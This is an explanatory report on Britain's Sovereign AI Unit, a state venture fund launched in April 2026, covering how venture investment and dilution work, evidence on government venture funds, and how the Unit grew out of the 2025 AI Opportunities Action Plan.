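# The UK's Sovereign AI Unit: the £500 million state venture fund launched in April 2026

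## What the fund is and how venture investment works

Sovereign AI is a venture capital fund inside the British government. It buys shares in young British AI companies, and it can also offer companies time on public supercomputers, quick visas for foreign researchers, grants and government contracts. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, launched it on 16 April 2026 with £500 million. Its official name is the Sovereign AI Unit, but it is also called the Sovereign AI Fund. The investor James Wise chairs it. On launch day, the government named one company whose shares the fund would buy, Callosum, and six others that would get computing time (*AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*).

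By early December 2026 the fund had bought shares in at least nine companies. The chip designer OLIX was the fifth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), and four more followed between October and the end of November. The government does not disclose what it paid for any of these shares. The fund's budget has also grown, but official figures for the increase differ. HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), put it at £60 million in October. A month later the Cabinet Office, in *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), put it at £140 million. The larger figure probably also counts the recent increase in a separate scheme through which the fund awards government contracts to AI companies. That scheme grew from £100 million to £180 million,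 which matches the £80 million difference.

### Shares in return for cash

A new technology company often spends money for years before it earns much from customers. Banks are a poor source of that money because they want regular repayments and something to seize if the repayments stop, and a startup can rarely offer either. A venture capital investor instead gives the company cash in exchange for new shares, which represent part of its ownership, and the company never has to repay the cash. The investor gets something back only if somebody later buys the shares, usually because a larger company takes over the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Investors call either event an exit, and it can take ten years.

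Unlike a grant, an equity investment gives the government shares in return for its money, and so a claim on the company's later success. Sovereign AI aims to earn a return for the taxpayer, as the law firm Bristows noted in *State capital meets supercomputing*.

Sovereign AI puts public money at risk, while most venture funds invest money that a small firm of partners has raised from pension funds, universities or rich families. The firm's investment committee decides which companies to back and on what terms. The partners usually collect a yearly fee and a share of any profit, called carried interest, which is often a fifth.

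### Funding rounds, valuation and dilution

Startups raise money by selling shares in funding rounds, perhaps eighteen months or two years apart. Each round is meant to pay for the work that will justify the next. The first substantial one is the seed round, when a company may have little more than its founders and an idea. Series A typically follows once there is a working product or strong evidence that one is coming. Series B, Series C and later rounds pay for expansion.

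No law defines these names, and AI funding rounds have become very large. Potential Sciences, which simulates chemistry for drug design, raised an eight-figure sum in what its founder called a seed round, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). Agon, which builds a "virtual battlefield" for testing military AI, raised $70 million in its Series A. CuspAI, which uses AI to look for new materials, raised $450 million in a Series B that Sovereign AI joined (Sovereign AI, 2026). The chip designer Fractile raised more than £500 million in its Series C, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

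Every round sets a valuation, which is the price of the whole company based on what investors pay for their part of it. Suppose two founders own all 8 million shares of a startup called Tarn. In its seed round, Tarn creates 2 million new shares and sells them at £1 each, and a venture fund buys half of them for £1 million. There are now 10 million shares at £1, so the valuation is £10 million and the fund owns a tenth of the company. Tarn does well and raises two more rounds from other investors, but the fund buys no more shares.

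| Round | Price per share | New shares | Cash raised | Total shares | Valuation after the round | Fund's stake | Stake's value on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | £1 | 2 million | £2 million | 10 million | £10 million | 10% | £1 million |
| Series A | £4 | 2.5 million | £10 million | 12.5 million | £50 million | 8% | £4 million |
| Series B | £16 | 3.125 million | £50 million | 15.625 million | £250 million | 6.4% | £16 million |

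The fund still holds a million shares, but its percentage falls because the total number of shares grows. This is called dilution. Here it does the fund no harm, because the share price has risen by more than enough to make up for it. If Tarn had struggled and new investors had offered only 50p a share at Series A, Tarn would have had to create 20 million shares to raise its £10 million. The fund's stake would have fallen to 3.3%, worth £500,000, which is half of what the fund paid.

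An investor that wants to keep its percentage has to buy shares in each new round. To keep a tenth of Tarn, the fund would have to buy 250,000 Series A shares for £1 million and then 312,500 Series B shares for £5 million. Venture funds commonly hold money back for this purpose. They also negotiate for a place in later rounds, because a successful startup can choose its investors and may not have room for everyone. One term they negotiate is a right of first refusal, a contractual right to be offered a deal before others. The UK government agreed such rights with several of the companies that got computing time at the launch.

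A valuation reported in the news may or may not include the cash the company has just raised. Tarn was worth £40 million before its Series A money arrived ("pre-money") and £50 million afterwards ("post-money"), and working out the investors' stake requires knowing which figure is being quoted. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million. Assuming the whole $70 million went on new shares, they make up about 15.6% of the company if the valuation is post-money and about 13.5% if it is pre-money. A valuation is also an estimate rather than cash. Tarn's £250 million is based on the price that a few buyers paid for a fifth of its shares. Those buyers may also have negotiated the right to get their money out first if the company is sold for a low price, which would make their shares worth more than everybody else's.

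### Why most investments fail and a few pay for the rest

Unlike Tarn, most startups don't succeed. The science may not work, nobody may want to pay for it, or a rival may get there first. Many companies run out of cash between funding rounds because they have to persuade investors again each time, and they close if too many refuse.

Investors accept this because a fund can lose only what it puts into a company, while its possible gain has no limit. Suppose a fund invests £1 million in each of ten companies. Six collapse and return nothing. Three are each sold for enough to give the fund its £1 million back. A larger company buys the tenth, Tarn, for £250 million, and the fund's 6.4% stake brings in £16 million. The fund has turned £10 million into £19 million. If Tarn had failed too, the fund would have got back only £3 million.

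Because of this pattern, venture investors prefer companies with a small chance of becoming enormous to sound businesses that will probably double in value, since doubling £1 million can't make up for six failures. The pattern also makes a young fund hard to judge. Weak companies tend to fail within a few years, while strong ones take much longer to reach a sale or a stock market listing. Until then, any gains are only on paper, from later funding rounds at higher prices. In early December 2026, Sovereign AI's first investment was less than eight months old.

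### Why funds invest together

A funding round usually has several investors. The lead investor negotiates the price and main terms, and usually invests the most. The others follow, investing on those terms. Sovereign AI leads some rounds and follows in others, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026).

Sharing a round lets each fund spread its money over more companies, which matters because most of them will fail. It also means that more than one investor checks the technology and the accounts, and that the startup has several backers who might pay for the next round. A fund that makes small investments can only join the bigger deals by sharing them. Wraight (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, gave the Sovereign AI fund's typical investment as £1 million to £10 million. Fractile's latest round valued it at more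 than £5 billion, so £10 million would buy less than 0.2% of the company.

Another reason for a public fund to invest alongside private investors is that they pay the same price with their own money, which provides some check on whether the price is sensible. *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), Sovereign AI's account of its strategy, describes its method as early-stage investment on market terms alongside private co-investors. For example, it invested in Agon's round alongside the venture firms Northzone, Lakestar, XYZ and Lux Capital.

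### Computing power

Young software companies once had few expenses besides salaries and laptops. AI companies also need, early on, a lot of compute, the processing power used to build and run AI models.

Most of that work happens on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, which requires many small calculations done at the same time, as AI does. A GPU can perform thousands of calculations at once, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026), but it uses a lot of power and produces a lot of heat. The usual measure of computing time is the GPU hour, which is one GPU used for one hour. Sovereign AI offers a startup up to a million GPU hours, enough to run 1,000 GPUs continuously for about six weeks, or 114 for a year.

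A company uses this time for training and inference. Training means making a model. The computer works through many examples, such as text, images or the structures of molecules, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs are close to what the examples call for. Developers repeat the process many times with different designs, and some attempts fail. Inference means using the finished model. A customer enters a question or a scan, and the model produces an answer. A single answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the total cost rises with every customer. Inference accounts for a growing share of the cost of using AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Several companies that the fund supports, including Fractile and the software firm Doubleword, are trying to reduce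 the cost of computing.

A startup can rent GPUs from a cloud company, but it gets the cash to do so by selling shares. At an assumed rent of £2 per GPU hour, a million hours would cost £2 million. Tarn's founders gave up a fifth of the company to raise that amount in its seed round, and spending it all on GPUs would leave nothing for staff. Free computing time lets a company run its experiments before it has to sell as many shares, and perhaps go to investors with a working model and ask for a better price. Demand for the public machines has been heavy. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), published in June, reports over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU hours.

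### The public bodies involved

- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched the fund. The government abolished the department in July 2026.
- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST) took over part of DSIT's work.
- The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, has announced most of the fund's investments since August 2026.
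- HM Treasury is the finance ministry. Its head, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced the fund's extra money.
- The British Business Bank is a state-owned bank that helps smaller companies find finance. It has invested in Fractile alongside the fund.
- The National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) is an older government venture fund for "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military or security uses. Agon was its first investment directly alongside Sovereign AI.
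- The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the national network of publicly funded AI supercomputers, among them Isambard-AI in Bristol. The fund's free GPU hours are hours on these machines.

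## Before 2025: British technology companies sold abroad, and the record of state venture funds

Sovereign AI describes DeepMind and Arm as standout successes of British technology, but says too many other companies have had to raise capital abroad. Both DeepMind and Arm came under foreign ownership.

### DeepMind and Arm

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had been running DeepMind, a London AI research company, for only a few years when Google bought it. Google confirmed the purchase on 27 January 2014 but gave no price. Press reports put it between $400 million and $500 million, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* put it at £400 million, then worth more than $600 million. DeepMind stayed in London. Its foreign investors before the sale included the American firm Founders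 Fund and Horizons Ventures of Hong Kong, MrWeb reported.

Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors that other companies build into devices such as phones. On 18 July 2016 the Japanese technology group SoftBank agreed to buy it for £24.3 billion ($32.2 billion), according to Fortune's *SoftBank Agrees to Buy Major Chip Firm for $32 Billion* (2016). The offer of £17 a share was 43% above Arm's last closing price, and SoftBank promised to double Arm's British workforce within five years (Arm, 2016). The sale closed that September, and Arm left the London Stock Exchange.

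The two sales are different problems. Arm was a large listed company, and its shareholders sold because SoftBank offered far more than the market price. A fund that buys small stakes in startups could not have prevented the sale. But the former shareholders missed a great deal of later growth. SoftBank listed Arm in New York in 2023. By October 2025 Arm was worth about $159 billion, according to data in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *State of UK Deep Tech 2025* (2025), and this was roughly five times what SoftBank had paid.

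### Where growing companies find money

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Bleeding to death* (2025) describes the wider problem. In a debate a month later, a committee member called Britain "brilliant at research and good at start-ups" but said it was failing at scale-ups, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autumn Budget 2025 Debate* (2025). A scale-up is a startup that now needs much larger sums to grow.

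The figures mostly support this. The Royal Academy of Engineering studied "deep tech" companies, which build on new science or engineering and need a lot of time and money before they can sell anything. British investors' participation falls from 57% at the seed stage to under 10% at the late stage, where American investors supply 59% of the funding. The academy also followed startups that raised a seed round between 2010 and 2020, and the table gives the percentage that reached each later round.

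| Home of the startup | Series A | Series B | Series C | Series D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.9% | 18.7% | 11.3% | 4.9% |
| United Kingdom | 29.7% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| Rest of Europe | 22.0% | 10.6% | 4.8% | 2.2% |

The funding gap between British and American startups opens before the late stages. About 41% of British startups that reached Series A went on to Series B, against 55% of American ones. The gap is widest at Series D, which a quarter of British Series C companies reached, against 43% of American ones. Early sales don't explain the difference, because at every stage British startups were also less likely than American ones to reach an exit.

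UK Private Capital, the trade body for venture and private equity investors, reports in *Venture Capital in the UK* (2026) that rounds with at least one foreign investor made up about 4% of the money British startups raised in deals below £1 million in 2025, and 85% in deals above £50 million. These figures overstate the foreign share of the money because they count the whole of a round even if a foreign investor supplied only a small part of it. The trade body mainly blames British pension funds. Defined contribution schemes, in which a worker's pension depends on how the investments perform, hold £249 billion, and their standard funds have put almost none of it into unlisted companies.

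Foreign buyers are also common when British startups are sold. American companies bought about 36% of the university spinouts sold between 2012 and 2021, British companies about a third, and European companies about 24%, according to Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy. DIGIT reported that American companies bought 72 spinouts and British companies 58 between 2022 and mid-2025. Tech Nation (2025) named the self-driving company Wayve among those that had turned to the United States for investment or an exit, and reported that others were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

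None of this shows that Britain loses an unusual number of companies. *UK biotech acquisitions* (Li and Nanda, 2026) compared the outcomes of about 10,000 biotech startups in six countries between 2006 and 2025. Foreign buyers bought 65% of the British startups that were sold, close to the 66% across Europe. In Switzerland, home to two of the world's largest drug companies, the figure was 81%. British drug companies make only 6% of the acquisitions in the data, so most buyers are bound to be foreign.

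Li and Nanda also found that better-funded startups are sold more often. In Britain, acquirers had bought 21.2% of the startups backed by leading global investors, but only 10.8% of those backed by domestic specialists. Stronger investors may pick stronger companies, so the comparison doesn't prove that money causes sales, but it does raise doubts that more late-stage capital would keep companies British-owned. Biotech is a special case because its startups often plan from the beginning to sell to a large drug company, but a well-funded AI company can also attract a foreign buyer.

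### What the state already did

The British Business Bank has invested public money in smaller companies since 2014. It mostly does this through private venture funds, which choose the companies, but since 2020 it has also bought shares directly. The British Business Bank (2026) reported that by mid-2026 it had directly invested more than £600 million in over 50 companies. Its first investment in a company is typically £10 million to £40 million, while Sovereign AI's usual range ends at £10 million.

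The bank lost £122 million in 2023/24, according to MoneyAge's *British Business Bank records £122m loss despite record level of commitments*, largely because its holdings fell in estimated value. It made pre-tax profits of £144 million and £426 million in the next two years. In its 2025/26 results, the British Business Bank (2026) claims to have "crowded in" £4.3 billion of private capital alongside £1.3 billion of public funding, meaning that it attracted private money that would otherwise have stayed away. Adding up the private money in the same deals cannot establish this, because some of it would have come anyway.

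British Patient Capital, a subsidiary that the British Business Bank set up in 2018, focuses on companies that need money for longer. By March 2024 its investments and commitments came to £2.29 billion, and the funds it backed had raised another £13.4 billion from other investors, according to the British Business Bank's *British Patient Capital*. Its main programme had returned 12.5% a year since it began, down from 32.9% on the same measure two years earlier (UKTN, 2022). The difference shows how far a young portfolio's return depends on current valuations. The British Business Bank (2023) reported that, in an evaluation of the programme, 25% of the companies surveyed said they would not have grown without its money, and another 50% said growth would have taken longer. The portfolio also included Wayve, which still sought capital from America.

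The Future Fund was a pandemic rescue scheme, open to applications from May 2020 to January 2021. It lent companies between £125,000 and £5 million each, on condition that private investors put in at least as much. The loans could convert into shares. In total, the fund lent £1.14 billion to 1,190 companies, according to the British Business Bank's *Future Fund evaluation report* (2023).

The British Business Bank's *Future Fund Portfolio Overview* (2026) shows that by 30 June 2026, 408 of the Future Fund's investments, about a third, had ended in insolvency. The state had sold 124 for cash and still held shares in 645 companies, including CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power. The state probably got those shares when CoreWeave bought a British company and paid in stock. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Taxpayers Lose £400 Million on Covid Startup Rescue Fund* (2025) reports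 that in March 2025 the portfolio was worth £609 million and the government had collected another £128 million, which left taxpayers about £400 million down.

NSSIF, the government's fund for dual-use technology, is harder to assess. It invests both directly and through private funds. The British Business Bank's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* describes the fund's purpose and fields but doesn't give the total invested or the return. Tech.eu's *the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF)* (2026), an incomplete database entry, lists four funding rounds in 2025 and 2026 that raised a total of €368 million from all investors.

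### Research on government venture capital

To tell whether a state fund helps, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. The consultancy RSM tried this for the Future Fund by comparing 504 companies the fund had backed with 235 similar companies it had not. RSM compared their fundraising, valuation, survival, turnover and employment in 2021 and 2022. The results were mixed, and it was too early to measure the scheme's effect, according to the British Business Bank's *Future Fund early assessment report update 2023* (2023).

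A later evaluation was more favourable. The British Business Bank's *Future Fund was critical for business survival finds independent assessment* reports that 70% of companies surveyed by RSM said they would have closed within 12 to 36 months without the money, and that nearly half went on to raise more private capital. The matched comparison is better evidence, because companies cannot know what would have happened to them without the money, and those that took it have some reason to speak well of it.

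*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies in many countries. Those with both state and private venture investors raised more money than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with state investors alone. They were also more likely to be sold or listed on a stock market, mostly because they had raised more money.

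In the same study, Brander and colleagues compared whole markets to test whether state money displaces private money. Markets with more state venture capital had more funding per company and more funded companies. If state money had replaced private money pound for pound, those markets would have had no more venture capital overall. Brander and colleagues concluded that state money largely adds to private money.

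Brander, Du and Hellmann's earlier working paper, *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2010), is less encouraging for a fund like Sovereign AI. They found that companies with mixed backing did better than privately backed ones only if the state supplied a moderate share of the money. Companies that got a large share from the state did worse, mainly when private venture capital was plentiful. The better results also came only from funds that governments supported but did not own outright.

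State and private funds might choose different kinds of companies, which would distort the comparison. Brander and colleagues addressed this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that affects a company's chance of getting state money but has no other connection with its success. Their tests suggested that hidden differences between the companies could not explain the results.

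Evidence from Canada is less favourable to state venture funds. Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008), in *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, used data on nearly every Canadian company with venture backing and found that those with government-sponsored investors did worse on several measures, including successful exits and patents. The researchers also found evidence, which they called suggestive, that subsidised funds had displaced private investors and given companies less useful help. Canada's schemes may also have had faults that other countries' schemes avoided.

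### The objection that governments choose badly

Critics of state venture funds argue that officials are poor judges of companies. Officials don't risk their own money, and ministers may press them to favour certain places or industries. The best startups can also raise money elsewhere, so a state fund may get the ones that private investors have turned down. Quinn writes in *Covid Era Future Fund Claims Growth, But at Steep Cost to Taxpayers* that the British Business Bank's own chief executive reportedly warned at the outset that the Future Fund would attract only "second-tier" companies.

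The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that the state should take early risks and keep shares, so that a few great successes pay for the failures. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* traces Labour's approach to this idea. Venture capital ordinarily works this way, so a long list of insolvencies proves little by itself. But the approach works only if the state invests in the great successes, which the critics doubt.

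Supporters also argue that a state fund need not compete with private investors. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed such a fund for the United States, which would take on risks that private investors cannot and so attract their money. This answers the objection where capital is short, but less well where private investors are already competing for deals.

Another reply is that officials can let professional investors choose the investments. British Patient Capital returned 12.5% a year, close to the 13.3% that UK Private Capital reports for British venture funds over the ten years to the end of 2024, although the periods differ. The Future Fund also relied on private investors, through its matching rule, but it lost money. A loss was likely because it was a rescue scheme in a crisis, but matching alone evidently does not guarantee good investments.

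State investors may also improve with practice. The Scottish National Investment Bank (2026) called its losses "challenging" and traced many of them to its first three years, before it tightened its investment conditions in 2023.

### Lessons for a new fund

The evidence suggests several tests for Sovereign AI:

- Private investors should supply most of the money in each round. The 2010 results favour a moderate state share.
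- The fund should look for places where private money is scarce. AI as a whole is not an obvious one, since British AI companies raised a record £5.4 billion in 2025, according to the British Business Bank's *Small Business Equity Tracker*.
- Ministers should stay out of individual decisions. Sovereign AI belongs to the government outright, so the best results in the research do not cover it, and it needs rules that protect its independence.
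- The fund should ask why a company wants state money. A private investor's willingness to match it is not enough.
- Companies need a route to the next round. British startups already fall behind American ones at Series B, so a small early stake may do little unless the fund, the British Business Bank or private investors can follow it with much more.
- The government should track what happens after a foreign takeover. Li and Nanda know of no systematic record of whether jobs, research and intellectual property stay in Britain when a biotech startup is sold.
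- The fund should publish its failures as well as its successes, and evaluators should compare its companies with similar ones that it did not back. Early rises in valuation are weak evidence.

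## January 2025 to March 2026: from a recommendation to a fund

Sovereign AI began as the last of 50 recommendations in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, had commissioned the plan from the technology investor Matt Clifford within days of the July 2024 election, and the government published it on 13 January 2025. Clifford wanted the new body to do other jobs besides buying shares in companies, and it did several of those first, partly because it had no money to invest until April 2026.

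### Clifford's recommendation

Clifford recommended creating a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with the task of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI" (meaning the most capable AI systems of the day). By a stake he meant a share of the profits and some influence over how companies and governments control the technology. He wanted the unit to be closer to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which steered the country's postwar industrial growth, or to Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, than to an investment fund.

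Clifford proposed that the unit should be able to:

- buy shares in AI companies, for example by joining startups' funding rounds
- form joint ventures with private partners, and help to create new companies
- make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that a company has not yet finished
- provide sites for data centres in Britain and arrange access to computing power in allied countries
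- give companies access to valuable public datasets and research
- bring foreign researchers to Britain and persuade promising founders to move there
- put companies in touch with the national security agencies.

He also left open which companies the unit should deal with. It could help found new ones, support existing startups, or make agreements with companies already at the frontier, most of which were American. A startup needs cash and will give up shares to get it, but a large American AI company can raise billions from private investors, so the British government has to offer it something else, such as data or a chance to work with public services.

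The government accepted the recommendation on the day it published the plan, but in a weaker form. In its formal response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), it promised a "new function" with four main tools and did not mention buying shares. Companies would get help from AI Growth Zones, which are areas with easier planning rules and better access to electricity for data centres. The government would also explore giving them public data, help their recruits move to Britain, and introduce them to the security agencies.

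Money may explain the omission. In February 2025 the Conservative MP Alan Mak asked about UK Sovereign AI's budget. DSIT, the technology department, declined to speculate before that year's Spending Review, according to Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Mak*.

### Agreements with foreign AI companies

The Unit's first publicly announced work was an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it on 13 February 2025. The government announced it the next day in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* and credited it to "the UK's new Sovereign AI unit".

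Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and use public services online. They also planned to look at scientific research, support for startups and the supply chain for advanced AI. Anthropic would contribute data on how people use its models at work. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, includes no money, gives Britain no shares in Anthropic and doesn't name the Unit.

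The government wanted more agreements of this kind. It published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) that June and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July. The agreement with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, covers defence as well as public services. It isn't binding either, and it doesn't mention the Unit, so the Unit's part in it is unclear.

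### A drug dataset, a fellowship and computing time

The Unit's first large funding commitment was up to £8 million for OpenBind, a group of researchers who would build a dataset for designing drugs. The government announced it on 9 June 2025 in *UK to become world leader in drug discovery*.

Many drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein in the body. An AI model can learn to predict which molecules will attach to which proteins, and how strongly, but it needs many measured examples. OpenBind would produce them at Diamond Light Source in Oxfordshire, which uses an electron accelerator to make very bright X-rays. Researchers grow crystals of a protein, add a candidate molecule, pass X-rays through the crystals, and work out where the atoms are from how the X-rays scatter. Automation lets them repeat this on a large scale. The aim was to collect more than 500,000 structures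 and measurements of binding strength over five years, 20 times as much as all the public data from the previous half century. The government said OpenBind could cut the cost of developing drugs by up to £100 billion, but gave no calculation.

The £8 million bought data rather than shares, although ministers called it an investment. The dataset is meant to be open, so foreign companies can use it too. Joshua Meier, who runs the American company Chai Discovery, welcomed it as data his company needs for its models. British researchers gain experience and equipment, and British companies may benefit from being close to them, but the state has no claim on the profits from drugs designed with the data.

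A day after the OpenBind announcement, the venture firm Pillar VC (2025) reported that the Unit would provide up to £5 million to expand Encode, a fellowship that places AI researchers in scientific laboratories for a year. Pillar VC runs Encode with support from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA (2025) quoted Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI, as saying the fellowship would help "build up our sovereign AI capabilities". ARIA (2026) reported more than 1,400 applicants from 116 countries for the second group of fellows, who were due to start in September 2026.

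The Unit also gave researchers time on the AI Research Resource. Some of that time went to MACE, a University of Cambridge model that simulates how atoms behave and can help scientists look for new materials.

OpenBind and Encode together could receive at most £13 million. Both involved British AI, but neither was likely to produce a "national champion", ministers' term for the large British AI companies they hoped to create.

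### Up to £500 million

Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, gave the Unit its main budget in the Spending Review of 11 June 2025, which set government departments' budgets for several years. The Unit would get up to £500 million and work with the British Business Bank to "support the emergence of national AI champions", according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The £500 million was a quarter of the £2 billion Reeves allotted to the Action Plan. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, got £240 million.

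The £2 billion covers the financial years 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025*. This matches HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), where capital budgets run until 2029-30. If the Unit's money covers the same four years, it averages at most £125 million a year. British financial years start in April, so the Unit had to wait almost ten months for the new money.

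The government's Industrial Strategy, published on 23 June, again paired the Unit with the British Business Bank and included some measures of success. techUK's *Industrial Strategy 2025*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, lists them as the investment attracted, the number of startups supported, the results of partnerships and Britain's place in AI research rankings. The list does not include a financial return for taxpayers, and the Unit could do well on all four measures without owning shares in any company.

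### From the British Business Bank to a separate fund

At first, ministers expected the British Business Bank to handle the investments. Kanishka Narayan (2025), a junior minister at DSIT, said in *Sovereign AI Unit*, a written answer to Parliament on 16 September, that the Unit would help promising companies "with investment via the British Business Bank". Narayan added that it would also use government contracts, help with regulation, and access to data, researchers and computing power. A month later, Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Unit would combine equity investment with other forms of support, presenting share purchases as part of the Unit's own job.

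On 20 November the government announcement *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment* named James Wise as the Unit's chair. Wise is a partner at Balderton Capital, a London venture capital firm. The announcement described the Unit as the future "go-to fund" for promising British startups and scale-ups. Wise called it "a new type of government fund" that would support companies building essential parts of Britain's AI infrastructure and economy. He also wanted it to make "a meaningful return for the British taxpayer", an aim the June measures had not included.

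Choosing a venture capitalist made sense for a fund that had to compete for deals. Founders and other investors already knew Wise, and he understood how they negotiate. But TechRound's *UK Government Launch Sovereign AI Unit* reported that he would remain a partner at Balderton while chairing the fund. This created a difficulty, because Balderton invests in the same kinds of companies.

The Unit had not yet given up its other work. According to techUK's *UK Government launches ‘AI for Science Strategy’*, the strategy, published the same month, gave the Unit the job of inviting proposals for autonomous laboratories, where machines carry out experiments without human help. The November package also included up to £100 million for an advance market commitment, one of the tools Clifford had proposed. The government would be the first customer for British AI hardware companies.

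By January 2026 the plan for the investments had changed. In its progress update of 29 January, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the government announced that the Unit's "next phase" would begin in April, with Wise as chair and DSIT in charge of delivery. The passage does not mention the British Business Bank. DSIT would instead have to build its own investment team. This gave the Unit more freedom to combine shares with computing time and other public support, but also meant that a new team inside a government department would choose the companies.

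### British companies become the focus

The change in purpose is clearest in a letter that ministers placed in the House of Lords library. Baroness Kidron had asked what the Unit was meant to focus on. Leong (2025), a government whip in the Lords, replied that its focus was "firmly on high potential UK companies". The letter is dated 19 January 2025, evidently a slip for 2026, because he described projects that the government did not announce until June 2025.

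Leong said the Unit's mission was to strengthen Britain's ability to obtain, influence and, where necessary, control critical AI. But he did not think Britain could or should make everything itself, since modern AI depends on a global supply chain. He said Britain would keep working with the companies that had the most capable models, as part of the government's "wider approach" rather than as the Unit's job.

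A year earlier, the government had presented an agreement with Anthropic, one of those companies, as the Unit's first achievement. The January 2026 update listed OpenBind, Encode and computing time for MACE among the Unit's first-year achievements, but not the Anthropic agreement. Leong's claim that the Unit had "already invested heavily" was generous, because his two examples were the same £8 million and £5 million commitments, which together equalled 2.6% of the £500 million budget.

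### When the Unit began

Official and outside accounts differ on when the Unit started. The government called it "new" in February 2025 and "newly established" that June. Starmer used "newly established" again in the January 2026 update, although its later pages cover the Unit's first year. Leong wrote that the government had established the Unit a year before, while Wise had said in November 2025 that it "will launch next year". Among outside accounts, the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) puts the founding in 2025, but Computer Weekly (2026) traced the fund to the plans of November 2025.

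Most of these accounts are compatible because they give dates for different events. The government was crediting work to a unit of that name by February 2025. Reeves gave it a budget in June 2025, and the money became available in April 2026. April 2026 is therefore the fairer starting point for judging the Unit's record as an investor, although it had already had about 14 months to prepare.

### Preparing to invest

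As part of that preparation, the Sovereign AI Unit advertised for a managing partner to write its investment strategy, find and assess companies, and complete the deals (*Managing Partner*, undated). Candidates needed a record of leadership in "deep tech" investment and significant experience in an investment firm, an AI laboratory or startups. The managing partner would also control a "multi-million pound operating budget". By the time of the launch, Josephine Kant was leading the fund's venture investing (Kaura, 2026, *Sovereign AI Unit opens for business*).

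On 19 March 2026 Narayan answered a question about the merits of the state taking shares in AI companies. He now called Sovereign AI "a new government VC fund" (Narayan, 2026) and said direct equity investment would be central to its mission. He argued that the fund would anchor important companies in Britain and give the country a stake in their technology. He did not explain how it would keep companies in Britain, and a small shareholding alone would not stop one from moving abroad or accepting a foreign buyer.

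The Unit kept several of Clifford's other ideas as extra help for companies. Before the fund opened, it was considering startups for free computing time, and on launch day it was in talks with around 30 firms about access to the public supercomputers, according to the UK government. The same day, it announced its first funding call for new datasets and similar resources, extending the kind of work it had begun with OpenBind.

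## The argument for the fund: "AI maker, not AI taker"

Ministers explained the fund's focus on British companies with a slogan from Clifford's plan, that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". This means Britain should build some AI itself, so that it earns part of the profits and has some say in how the technology develops, instead of only using other people's AI on their terms. Clifford and Kendall both used the phrase, but Clifford was asking for more than Kendall was.

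### From the Action Plan to the launch

In the UK government's January 2025 plan, being a maker meant having British companies at the frontier. Clifford wanted national champions at important layers of the "AI stack", the chain of energy, chips, data centres, models and applications behind any AI product. He did not expect private investors to pay for a new rival to the leading companies within two or three years, so he thought the state would have to help.

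Clifford called this an "asymmetric bet". Nobody knew how far AI would advance, but he thought Britain had more to lose by investing too little than by investing too much. That is a reason to have a stake in AI, but not necessarily in British companies. The government could profit from AI by buying shares in American companies, so the case for British ones has to rest on influence, jobs and security.

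At the launch on 16 April 2026, Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, said that being a maker would give Britain greater control over AI and greater benefits from it. This set a lower bar, because a company could contribute without being near the frontier. On 27 April, in the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, Kendall applied the slogan to a single investment, in Ineffable Intelligence. This company was closer to what Clifford had meant, because the former DeepMind scientist David Silver founded it to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human data.

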